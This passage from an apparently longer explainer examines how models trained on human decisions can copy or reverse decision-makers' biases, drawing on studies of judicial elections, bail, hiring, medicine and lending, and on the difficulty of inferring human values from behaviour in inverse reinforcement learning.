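But doctors also failed to test many patients at high risk. Payment per test cannot explain this, because those tests would also have brought in revenue. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that health policy must account for doctors' mistakes as well as their incentives. In the formula for the loan officer, a doctor can have a private payoff, P, and also misjudge D, the benefit to the patient. Paying doctors a flat salary might remove the effect of P from future records, but the errors in judging D would remain.

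The study also includes "a separate algorithm of the physician", which predicts the doctors' decisions and is therefore close to an imitation model. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built it to understand the doctors' errors. It does not show how many unnecessary tests a hospital would order for financial reasons if such a model made the decisions.

### Judges facing re-election

Judges in most American states must win elections to keep their jobs. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) examined whether this affects sentencing, using 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Sitting judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent, and seldom lose.

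Huber and Gordon predicted otherwise because voters are more likely to hear about sentences that are too short than about ones that are too long. If a judge gives a short sentence and the offender commits another crime, the victims' families or the police may publicise the case. An excessive sentence rarely attracts such attention, because almost every prisoner complains that their sentence is too long. A judge who wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to be harsher, and the reason grows stronger as the election approaches.

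The results supported this. Judges about to face a vote gave sentences roughly three to four months longer than judges who had just won one, after allowing for the crime, the defendant's record and the recommended sentence. This was an increase of 24–37% on a median sentence of about a year. The lower figure comes from comparing each judge's sentences at different times, which rules out the explanation that harsher judges happened to be closer to an election. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to the elections. They consider this a low estimate, because even a newly elected judge may have the next vote in mind.

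Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found a similar pattern in Washington State in 2013. *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (Dippel and Poyker, 2019) reports that Berdejó and Yuchtman also found that the effect went away if the deadline for candidates passed without a challenger to the judge. This is good evidence that the threat of losing was responsible, since the election was still months away.

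Dippel and Poyker looked for the same effect in ten states, using sentences for assault, robbery, rape and murder. Just before an election, sentences were 15.2 months longer in Pennsylvania (22% of the state's average sentence), 4.3 months longer in Washington (6%) and 3.0 months longer in North Carolina (7%). Only North Carolina's increase was statistically significant under both of their main ways of calculating the margin of error. They found no clear effect in the other seven states, although the data from several were too noisy to rule one out. The effect tended to be stronger where judges faced more competition for their seats.

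A decision-maker's interests can also affect one group more than others. Harvey and Yntiso (2021), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals*, cite Park (2017), who found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became harsher towards Black defendants as the election approached, but not towards others. But Dippel and Poyker mention a study of North Carolina that found a larger effect for white defendants, and their own data showed no statistically significant racial difference in any state.

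Some people would call electoral pressure democratic accountability. Taylor (2022) found that, over 38 years, states that re-elect trial judges were generally more punitive than states without judicial elections, and that this reflected the public's political views. If voters are entitled to influence sentencing, some of the additional harshness may express a legitimate value. That would not justify giving two similar offenders different sentences because only one of their judges is up for election this year. It is also unclear what sentences voters want. Huber and Gordon describe a 1989 experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper report of a case wanted a harsher sentence, but far fewer did after reading a detailed account of the court proceedings.

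Here too, we can only infer what a sentencing model would learn from these judges. Suppose sentences rise steadily by four months over a judge's term. A model trained without election dates would average over the whole term and give every defendant about two extra months. It would be an improvement that sentences no longer depended on the election date, but the average effect of the judges' interest would remain. If the data included election dates, a developer could use the model to predict the sentence a newly elected judge would give, but that prediction would still reflect any pressure judges feel throughout their terms.

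### Whether interests cancel out

The evidence from lending, medicine and sentencing is about how people behave when they have something to gain. No published study appears to have trained a model to imitate such decisions and measured how much of the distortion it copied. The lending data would suit such a test well. Researchers could train a model on the examiners' approvals and check whether the marginal immigrant applicants it accepted were more profitable than the marginal native-born ones.

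Interests that vary independently between decision-makers would mostly average out over thousands of decisions, as the recruiter's moods did in the earlier example. One officer may want to please a local builder, for instance, while another has quarrelled with him. An interest that all the officers share does not average out, so a model can still copy the distortion it causes. If the bank also pays every officer £5 for each approval, the average payoff will include that £5 however many officers there are.

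The examiners at the British lender shared an interest because the company evaluated them all on short-run results. Hiring more examiners on the same terms would have produced more data with the same distortion. Obermeyer and Mullainathan note that doctors vary but on average do more than they should, so their differences do not cancel out.

Huber and Gordon found a clear average increase in sentence length before elections, and further tests favoured their theory that elections push judges only towards harshness. Older theories predicted that lenient judges would become harsher and harsh judges more lenient, as both moved towards what voters wanted, so the two effects might cancel out in a district with equal numbers of each. A model trained on cases from many states would learn a weaker version of the increase, because judges in some states seem not to respond to elections. But Dippel and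 Poyker found no state where sentences became significantly shorter before an election, so nothing in their data would offset the increase elsewhere.

Interests that differ from person to person may still not cancel out if they all favour the same decision. If ten officers each approve loans for their own friends, they help different people, but none has an offsetting reason to refuse anyone. A model trained on their decisions would be slightly too lenient with applicants in general.

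An interest is also easier to detect when it varies. Pennsylvania's judges face election in different years, so Huber and Gordon could compare sentences given under more and less electoral pressure. An interest that affects everyone equally and constantly allows no such comparison, and averaging does not remove it. Dobbie and colleagues needed the British lender's records of how much borrowers eventually paid, as well as its approvals, to discover that its examiners were turning away profitable customers.

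## Training on outcomes instead of decisions

If prejudice and self-interest influenced past decisions, an obvious remedy is to train models on the outcomes of those decisions instead. Researchers did this with New York's bail records and the British lender's profits.

Past decisions still affect an outcome model because they determine which outcomes are observed. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call such data selective labels because outcomes are observed only for the people the decision-maker selected. Prejudice in the selection can distort a model trained on these outcomes, often in the opposite direction from what most people would expect.

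### How prejudice can favour its target

The recruiter in the running example adds an applicant's test score, m, to her unrecorded impression of the applicant, u. She shortlists men when m + u is at least 5 and women when it is at least 6. Suppose that her impressions are accurate, so that an applicant's job performance would equal m + u, and that the employer hires everyone she shortlists. Men and women who scored 5 on the test would perform equally well on average, at 5, because the impressions average zero.

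The employer sees only how the shortlisted applicants perform. A man with a test score of 5 needed an impression between 0 and 2 to be shortlisted, so the shortlisted men with that score perform at 6.0 on average. A woman with the same score needed an impression between 1 and 2, so the shortlisted women average 6.5. An outcome model with test score and sex among its features will therefore predict, for applicants who scored 5, 6.0 for any man and 6.5 for any woman.

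Both predictions are too high, but the one for women is further off. The same half-point gap appears at every score between 4 and 7, and it grows with the recruiter's prejudice; if women had needed a total of 6.5 instead of 6, the model would predict 6.75 for a woman who scored 5. If the employer now hires everyone with a predicted performance of at least 6.25, men will need a test score of 5.5 and women only 4.5, whereas the recruiter required a point more from women than from men.

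Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this effect bias reversal. The more prejudiced the selection was against a group, the more the outcome-trained model favours that group. Deleting the applicant's sex may not prevent this. If the women's club from the earlier example stayed on the résumés, the model would predict 6.5 for applicants who scored 5 and listed the club, and about 6.1 for everyone else with that score. It would therefore count the club in applicants' favour, whereas the imitation model counted it against them.

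### The general result

Rambachan and Roth set out their argument with police searches, where prejudice produces more data about a group instead of less. An officer sees facts that will go on file, X, such as a pedestrian's age and the time and place of the stop. The officer also notices things that will not, U, such as how the person is behaving. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, each search costs c, and searching a Black pedestrian brings an extra payoff of τ. The officer therefore searches when

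P(contraband | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR

where R is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one. The term τ can stand for dislike or for a mistaken belief, because either would make the officer search Black pedestrians on weaker grounds.

The proof is short. Let μ be the true share of people with given recorded facts who carry contraband, and let U* be the amount by which the officer's unrecorded knowledge raises or lowers that figure for one person. The officer searches a Black pedestrian if μ + U* ≥ c − τ, which means that U* must be at least c − τ − μ. A model trained on completed searches predicts

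μ + the average of U* among people whose U* is at least c − τ − μ

More prejudice lowers this minimum, so officers also search people who looked less suspicious. The average therefore falls, and the model rates Black pedestrians as less risky. In the extreme case, officers search every Black pedestrian, and the model's predictions for them are correct, while its predictions for white pedestrians remain too high. In hiring, prejudice raises the minimum, but the same proof applies with the sign of τ changed.

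Whether a model inherits the decision-makers' bias depends on what it learns to predict. To keep people who were never selected in the training data, developers can train the model to predict the decision itself, or they can record everyone who was not selected as a failure. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes both approaches as common in hiring software. Rambachan and Roth prove that both lead to bias inheritance, meaning that the more prejudiced the decisions are against a group, the less favourably the model treats that group.

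The running example illustrates all three cases if success means a performance of at least 5.5. If the employer hired every applicant with a test score of 5, 37.5% of the men and the same share of the women would succeed.

| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Prediction for men | Prediction for women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Shortlisted applicants only | 75% | 100% | Bias reversal |
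| Being shortlisted | All applicants | 50% | 25% | Bias inheritance |
| Being shortlisted and succeeding | All applicants | 37.5% | 25% | Bias inheritance |

These theorems compare a model trained on more prejudiced decisions with one trained on less prejudiced ones. They do not prove that either model is fair, or that it treats the group better than the human decision-maker did.

Rambachan and Roth tested the result on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only searches of Black and white pedestrians, and used part of the data to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband. They used the officer's stated reason for the stop in these estimates but withheld it from the models under test. In the rest of the data, they deleted the results of searches that an officer with a chosen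 level of prejudice would not have made. They always kept half of the searches, but raised the share involving Black pedestrians from 80% to 95%.

As the prejudice increased, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of the ranking, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more there. The simulation shows that the theory can hold in a real dataset of limited size. But Rambachan and Roth added the prejudice using the rule their theory assumes, so it cannot show whether actual New York officers' prejudice had this effect.

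### When the reversal fails

Bias reversal requires the decision-maker to know something useful that is not on file. If the recruiter's impressions reflected only her mood, performance would depend on the test score alone. Shortlisted men and women who scored 5 would then all perform at 5, and an outcome model would treat them equally. Her judgement can also contain some random error, since Rambachan and Roth show that their result generally holds when the errors are unrelated to the outcome.

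The prejudice must also affect only who is selected, not how their outcomes are measured. If supervisors marked every woman's performance down by a point, the shortlisted women who scored 5 would appear to average 5.5 instead of 6.5. The model would then rate women below men, although the women who got in were better. The same problem would arise in policing if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored it on white ones.

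Removing race or sex from the features can also change the direction of the effect. Suppose prejudice leads officers to search more Black pedestrians in a mostly white neighbourhood, and these searches seldom find anything. A model that cannot use race will lower its estimate of risk for everyone in that neighbourhood, so most of the people who benefit will be white.

A model that overrates a group can also cost an employer money. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits a firm makes when it screens applicants from a disadvantaged group with an outcome model and with an imitation model. In the simulations, half of the applicants are qualified, and the firm gains 5 from hiring a qualified person and loses 6 from hiring an unqualified one. Hiring everyone would therefore lose the firm an average of 0.5 per applicant.

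If an earlier decision-maker was so prejudiced that they accepted only outstanding members of the group, the outcome model will predict that nearly everyone in the group is qualified. The firm will hire them all and lose close to 0.5 per applicant. With the imitation model, it will reject almost everyone and roughly break even. If the earlier decision-maker accepted everyone, the outcome model has no missing labels, and the firm earns as much as the recorded facts allow. Jin proves, under some technical assumptions, that the two models are equally profitable at a single level of prejudice. The firm earns more with the outcome model only when prejudice is below that level.

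This is a weak argument for imitation, because the imitation model avoids losses by rejecting most of the group, including its qualified members. The firm in Jin's analysis also accepts the scores as accurate. A firm that knew how its data were selected might correct for this, or collect new data by hiring some people the model would reject.

### Evidence from hiring

Employers seldom have good performance records for many recruits, so the "outcome" in a hiring model is often another human judgement. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a large company that trained a model to choose whom to interview for software engineering jobs. The company used several hundred thousand past applications, each labelled by whether it had made the applicant an offer. That label recorded interviewers' opinions of applicants before anyone knew how they would perform in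 the job. It also counted applicants whom screeners had rejected without an interview as failures, which is one of the two approaches that lead a model to inherit bias.

The company then ran a randomised experiment. Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 went straight to an interview, while the usual human screeners assessed the others. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. Skipping the screening raised the share of these applicants who got an interview from about 50% to 80%. The screeners would have turned down the additional interviewees, most often for a lack of qualifications.

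Applicants chosen only by the model were 14% more likely to receive an offer than those chosen by both the model and the screeners, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the code they added and deleted. The gains came from less conventional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. The paper is a draft with several figures still blank, so its exact estimates are somewhat uncertain.

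Cowgill attributes this success to the screeners' inconsistency. Suppose a screener has to choose between a graduate of a famous college, who has a 30% chance of passing the interview, and a graduate of an obscure one, who has a 60% chance. The screener prefers the famous college but, because of passing moods, picks the other applicant in a fraction q of such cases. The records will then contain a success for the obscure college in 0.6q of the cases and for the famous one in 0.3(1 − q), so the obscure college has more recorded successes once q is more than a third.

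Above that point, a model trained on the files will always choose the better applicant, even if the screener did so less than half the time. Below it, the model will never choose the better applicant, so it will do worse than the screener. Here, the inconsistency that averaging removes also provides evidence about the applicants whom screeners usually reject. If screeners apply a prejudice every time, there is no such evidence. If interviewers are sufficiently prejudiced against the same applicants, no amount of inconsistency among the screeners will correct the model.

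A model can inherit a screener's bias and still be better than the screener, though a more prejudiced screener would have produced a worse model.

Li and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result from 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, and the company hired about a tenth of those interviewed. Li and colleagues trained an outcome model to predict which interviewed applicants from 2016 and 2017 were hired, then had it choose among people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. They used the results of interviewed applicants with similar records to estimate how many of the model's choices the company would have hired.

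| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Outcome model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Outcome model with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The applicants the outcome model chose were about three times as likely to be hired as those the recruiters chose, but less than half as likely to be Black or Hispanic. The recruiters already under-selected Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up about 13% of the pool, and the model selected even fewer of them.

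Bias reversal may have been absent because the recruiters had little useful knowledge beyond what was recorded. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. If strict recruiters had relied on useful impressions, the people they chose should have been hired more often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases could also have affected the label, since managers decided whom to hire. It is impossible to tell from the data how much of the low figure is due to such biases, and how much to real differences between applicants or to the small number of Black and Hispanic interviewees the model could learn from.

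The model in the last row of the table deals with selective labels by collecting the missing information. It adds a bonus to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired, and the bonus is larger for people whose records are unlike those in the training data. After every 100 applicants, it updates its calculations with the results. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from this model, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share.

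The number of Black and Hispanic applicants the model chose did not clearly decline over the 16 months, as it would have if those applicants had done badly enough in interviews. A live trial would be a better test, because this was a simulation using old records and the model could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed.

In the same study, Li and colleagues also trained an imitation model to predict the recruiters' interview decisions, then had it and the outcome model each pick half of the people who had been interviewed. The company had hired 7.5% of those picked only by the imitation model and 16.7% of those picked only by the outcome model. This supports outcome training as a way to find people the company will hire, although that is what the outcome model had learned to predict.

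### Patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

A study of knee pain avoided both selective labels and expert judgement. Doctors use X-rays to grade the severity of osteoarthritis, and the grade affects who qualifies for a knee replacement. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, patients from poorer groups report more pain than others with the same grade. They are therefore more likely to miss out on surgery and to receive risky opioid painkillers. Some people suspected that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the additional pain.

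In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a model to use X-rays to predict patients' self-reported pain. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the data came from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the model on 2,877 of them and tested it on another 1,295. Because the data included X-rays and pain reports for these people, the researchers did not have to rely on outcomes for patients whom a doctor had chosen to treat.

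Black patients reported more pain than other patients. The doctors' grades accounted for 9% of this gap and the model's severity measure for 43%, according to slides on the National Academies website. That is 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The model's measure also accounted for 2.0 times as much of the pain gap by income and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education. Among patients with severe pain, using the model's measure instead of the radiologist's would double the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery.

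Because the model used only X-rays, the result suggests that part of the unexplained pain had physical causes in the knee that the standard grade missed. This inference would be weaker if the X-rays also revealed a patient's race, since the model could then have predicted more pain for Black patients without detecting its cause. A model trained on radiologists' grades would have had little chance of detecting the physical causes those grades missed, however many X-rays it was trained on.

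### What an outcome leaves out

Knee treatment aims largely to relieve pain, so a label that records pain leaves out relatively little. Many other decisions serve several purposes, and a single outcome may measure only one of them.

Suppose a judge is allowed to consider hardship as well as the risk that a defendant will miss court. One defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and is the only carer for two small children. Another has a 15% chance and no dependants. If the jail has room for only one, the judge could reasonably jail the second. A model trained on missed court dates would recommend jailing the first, and an analyst who counted only missed court dates would conclude that the judge had made a mistake.

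Omitted-payoff bias is the error of judging a decision by one outcome when the decision-maker rightly cared about other outcomes too. It makes decision-makers look worse at their jobs than they are, and if an institution then replaces them with a model trained on that one outcome, it stops pursuing its other aims. The problem was smaller in the New York bail study than it would be in sentencing, because the law on bail there recognised only one aim.

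The opposite mistake is to assume that every departure from the model's ranking had a good reason. A judge who releases a riskier defendant may be showing mercy, but may also be in a good mood or favour defendants of a certain race. Researchers cannot tell from the outcome data which of these explains the decision.

Analysts can sometimes test whether a proposed aim explains the decisions. Li and colleagues considered whether recruiters were passing over people who were likely to be hired in order to find people who would excel in the job. If so, the applicants whom recruiters tended to prefer should have done better once hired. Among 180 employees with performance ratings, those applicants were less likely to receive the top rating. The sample is very small and highly selected, and ratings would miss other aims, such as avoiding people who treat their colleagues badly. Still, the result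 doesn't support the idea that recruiters were giving up likely hires to get better performers.

Fairness between groups is especially at risk because the reversal works in both directions. Suppose the recruiter, in a place where the law allows it, requires one point less from women in order to broaden a mostly male workforce. Women with a test score of 5 then need an impression of only −1, so those shortlisted perform at 5.5 on average, compared with 6.0 for the men. An employer who trains an outcome model on their performance and hires everyone with a predicted performance of at least 6.25 will require a test score of 6.5 from women and 5.5 from men. The model penalizes women because the recruiter tried to help them, even though men and women with the same score are equally good.

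Choosing the outcome is a value judgement, which can be easy to miss when the outcome is chosen for convenience. In the best-known example, a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that allocated health resources using the cost of care as a proxy for illness. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* summarises the study as finding that measures such as health costs may put Black patients at a disadvantage.

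Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $6,000 a year to treat and the other $4,000 because she finds it harder to see a doctor. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needing more help. Cost depends partly on who could get care and what doctors decided to provide, even though it looks like an objective outcome.

The choice of outcome can also determine whether an institution finds bias. The British lender's examiners looked biased when judged by long-run profit, but not when judged by early defaults.

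A developer could train models on several outcomes and combine their predictions, but would then have to decide how much each outcome matters. For bail, this means deciding how many missed court dates are worth accepting to spare one person a month in jail. Records of missed court dates and days in jail do not contain that number. The developer could infer it from judges' decisions, but those also reflect the judges' prejudices and, where judges face re-election, their wish to keep their jobs.

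## Why choices alone do not reveal values

The recruiter in the running example shortlists a man if his test score and her impression of him add up to at least 5, but she requires a total of at least 6 for a woman. A developer who wants to learn the recruiter's values from her shortlists has to work out why she requires the extra point, and at least four explanations fit every decision she makes. She may dislike hiring women. She may wrongly expect women to perform a point worse than men with the same total. Her manager may prefer men and reward her for finding them. Or she may know that the test overstates women's ability by a point and require the extra point to correct for this.

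Suppose a woman scores 5 and makes an impression of 0.5. Her total is 5.5, and the recruiter rejects her whichever explanation is true.

| Explanation | Performance the recruiter expects | Actual performance if hired | What a machine should learn from the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of women | 5.5 | 5.5 | The recruiter wants good staff, and her dislike should not count |
| Mistaken belief | 4.5 | 5.5 | The recruiter wants good staff but has the facts wrong |
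| Manager's reward | 5.5 | 5.5 | The recruiter wants good staff, and her reward should not count |
| Better information | 4.5 | 4.5 | The recruiter wants good staff and knows something that is not on file |

If the recruiter is prejudiced and a machine treats the extra point she requires of women as expert knowledge, it will keep rejecting women who would do the job as well as the men it accepts. If she has better information and the machine removes the extra point as prejudice, it will shortlist some women who perform at only 4. Even then, the law might forbid a separate standard for women, and the employer would do better to replace the test. Finding out whether the test overstates women's ability takes evidence beyond the shortlists, such as records of how the shortlisted women performed.

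More than one explanation can be true at once. If dislike accounts for d points, mistaken belief for b, the manager's reward for r and better information for k, the shortlists show only that

d + b + r + k = 1

With a million more decisions, a researcher could measure total discrimination more precisely but still couldn't tell how much comes from preferences and how much from beliefs. Bohren and colleagues make the same point with "isodiscrimination curves", each of which contains all the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same amount of discrimination.

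Private knowledge is easy to overlook because, by definition, it isn't in the files. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that experts' decisions can seem mistaken only because the data lack something the experts saw. They look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. For the recruiter, subtracting a point from every woman's score would be enough. An analyst can learn from this what the recruiter would have had to know to justify her decisions, but not whether she knew it.

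### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of the problem. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, biases and errors. The behaviour, π, is a complete account of what the person would do in every situation, so

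p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows a person's policy π perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and wants to find R, the reward function that represents the person's values. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to name one of them. Watching the person for longer would not help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

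Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed policy π, so R and this planner together fit the behaviour perfectly.

Three extreme pairs fit whatever a person does. In the first, the recruiter is fully rational and wants exactly the decisions she made, so each one earns a reward of 1 and any alternative earns 0. In the second, she is indifferent. Every action earns 0, and she follows her rule without wanting anything. In the third, she is anti-rational and always picks what she wants least, so each decision she makes earns −1 and the alternative earns 0.

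A machine that served her would act very differently depending on which of these pairs it accepted. If she is fully rational, it should copy her decisions, including the extra point for women. If she is indifferent, it has no reason to prefer one applicant to another. If she is anti-rational, it should shortlist everyone she would reject.

Acting cautiously does not solve this either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. The observer cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

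### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. To test whether this principle rules out an explanation as odd as anti-rationality, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of each pair as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any pair that fits the behaviour also describes it, because applying the planner to the reward produces π. Such a pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three extreme pairs come close to this minimum. For example, a programmer could describe the fully rational pair by taking the program for π and adding a short instruction to reward whatever π does.

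A reasonable explanation has to contain more information, because it must specify what the person wants and how far each bias leads them away from it. The recruiter's rule needs one number for the extra point. An explanation that attributes 0.6 of the point to dislike and 0.4 to mistaken belief needs another number, which the rule does not contain. Describing real biases takes many such numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

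Choosing the simplest explanation also does not rule out the exact opposite of a reasonable one. A recruiter who wants good staff and is fairly competent at finding them makes the same choices as one who wants bad staff and is equally incompetent at finding them. The two descriptions are almost equally long, because one becomes the other by adding a minus sign to the reward (what the recruiter wants) and another to the planner (how the recruiter turns those wants into choices).

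The argument about opposites is the more secure of the two. The other rests on a conjecture that reasonable explanations are longer than the extreme ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. Even if that conjecture were false, an observer who favored the simplest explanation would still be unsure whether the recruiter wanted good staff or bad. Both arguments assume a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, since program length depends on the language.

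### Normative assumptions

Choosing between these explanations requires a normative assumption, which is a premise about what people value or how they err that does not come from the behaviour itself. For example, assuming that people do not consistently try to defeat their own aims rules out the anti-rational pair. Most inverse reinforcement learning relies on something like the assumption that people usually choose what is best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such premises to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts about what is without an additional assumption.

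They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls instead of folding. Only one pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites.

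In practice, a friend could probably tell which was true by watching Alice at other times, such as when she knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but note that people already make many normative assumptions when they interpret one another's behaviour.

### Preferences and beliefs in economics

Economists usually assume that people choose whatever they expect to serve their preferences best. This rules out anti-rational people, but economists must still separate preferences from beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game to show how hard this is. One player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness.

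Manski considers two kinds of proposer. A selfish one maximises their own expected payoff, while a fair-minded one cares equally about both players and maximises the expected product of their payoffs. Each may hold one of three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept an offer. With $100 to divide, they make the following offers.

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
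|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer rises from $0 to $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from $0 to $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from $0 to $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six combinations lead to an even split. For example, a selfish proposer with the belief in the last row expects a $50 offer to succeed 50% of the time, so it is worth $25 on average. A $40 offer would leave the proposer more money but succeed only 40% of the time, so it would be worth $24. A proposer who offers an even split may therefore value fairness or may fear that a lower offer would be refused.

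To infer values from choices, economists have usually assumed that people's beliefs are correct. Manski considers this assumption often highly implausible, and if it is wrong, the conclusion about values can be wrong too. In a simple model of schooling decisions, Manski found that researchers could mistakenly conclude that young people did not care how much education would raise their earnings. This could happen if the researchers wrongly assumed that young people took their own ability into account when estimating those earnings.

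Choices alone also do not show why an employer discriminates. In their wage experiment, Bohren and colleagues could tell dislike of a group from mistaken beliefs about it only because they had asked the employers what they believed.

The economists An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that researchers can recover both beliefs and preferences from a series of choices if they assume that people choose what is best for them given their beliefs. They apply their method to women's decisions about paid work. The assumption is normative, so their result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. If a recruiter's choices fit the model, the method might help to separate dislike from mistaken belief.

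Economists' models of repeated choice and inverse reinforcement learning now use much the same mathematics, including the same formula for the probability of each choice, according to a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But the two fields interpret the formula differently. In the economists' interpretation, choices look random because people respond to things researchers cannot see, as the recruiter responds to her impressions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the randomness is part of how the person chooses. An analyst can therefore read the same data as a sign of either hidden knowledge or inconsistency, depending on which interpretation they start with.

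### The inversion problem

Another difficulty is that people often act in ways they would not endorse on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the inversion problem, the task of inferring a mental state from behaviour, to sonar. A submarine commander cannot see the surrounding water and can only measure how long each sound takes to return. To turn those times into distances, she needs to know how fast sound travels in water. Without knowing this, she would learn little from another thousand echoes.

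For software that reads x-rays, the mental state is a radiologist's considered judgement, and the behaviour is the diagnosis they gave. The two can differ when the radiologist is tired, forgets how rare a disease is, or feels after a run of healthy patients that a sick one is due. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers added a picture of a gorilla to the last of a set of x-rays, and a large share of the radiologists did not notice it.

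Suppose that radiologists report a disease in 60% of the x-rays that show a certain faint shadow. A developer's estimate of this rate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 such x-rays, and by about half a point with 10,000. But the radiologists might all recognise the disease if they took their time, and miss it in 40% of these x-rays because they are tired. Or they might all consider the shadow harmless on reflection, and report the disease in 60% of them for fear of a lawsuit. A model that predicts 60% would match their reports equally well either way, and the developer could not learn from any number of additional x-rays and reports whether the shadow was a sign of disease.

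Records of how long each radiologist had been working before each diagnosis would help more. The developer might then find that the rate fell from 70% at the start of a shift to 50% at the end. To conclude that the early diagnoses are closer to the radiologists' real judgement, the developer must still assume that tiredness makes people worse at reading x-rays, which almost everyone would accept but which the diagnoses do not show.

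### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann offer a reply to their own argument, which the example of the tired radiologist also suggests. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, people must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine given a small set of these assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

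Shared assumptions about human nature rule out the strangest explanations, such as that the recruiter wants bad staff and keeps hiring good ones by mistake. They are less help in choosing between dislike, mistaken belief, self-interest and private knowledge, which are all ordinary explanations of human behaviour. People who agree about human nature in general can still disagree about which of these applies to the recruiter. A rejected applicant may call her prejudiced, while a colleague insists that she knows what the job requires. Shared assumptions can also include prejudices. If the colleague shares the recruiter's mistaken belief about women, her stricter standard for them will look like good judgement to him.

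Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these assumptions vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can affect what people say about their values. If a machine used one person's assumptions to interpret the recruiter's choices, what it learned would therefore partly reflect the person who made the assumptions.

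Developers could instead try to learn from data how people's goals lead to their behaviour, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. But this method requires examples where somebody already knows the person's goal. An experimenter can set the goal for a simple task, but to label a recruiter's motives, somebody would first have to decide which of the four explanations was correct.

### Whether an approximate model is enough

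A more practical reply is that value learning may not need a perfect model of human error, if a nearly correct model yields nearly correct values. The running example offers some support. Suppose the recruiter's extra point comes entirely from a mistaken belief, but the machine treats her beliefs as accurate. It will wrongly infer a dislike worth one point. If the mistaken belief were worth only a tenth of a point, the inferred dislike would also be a tenth of a point.

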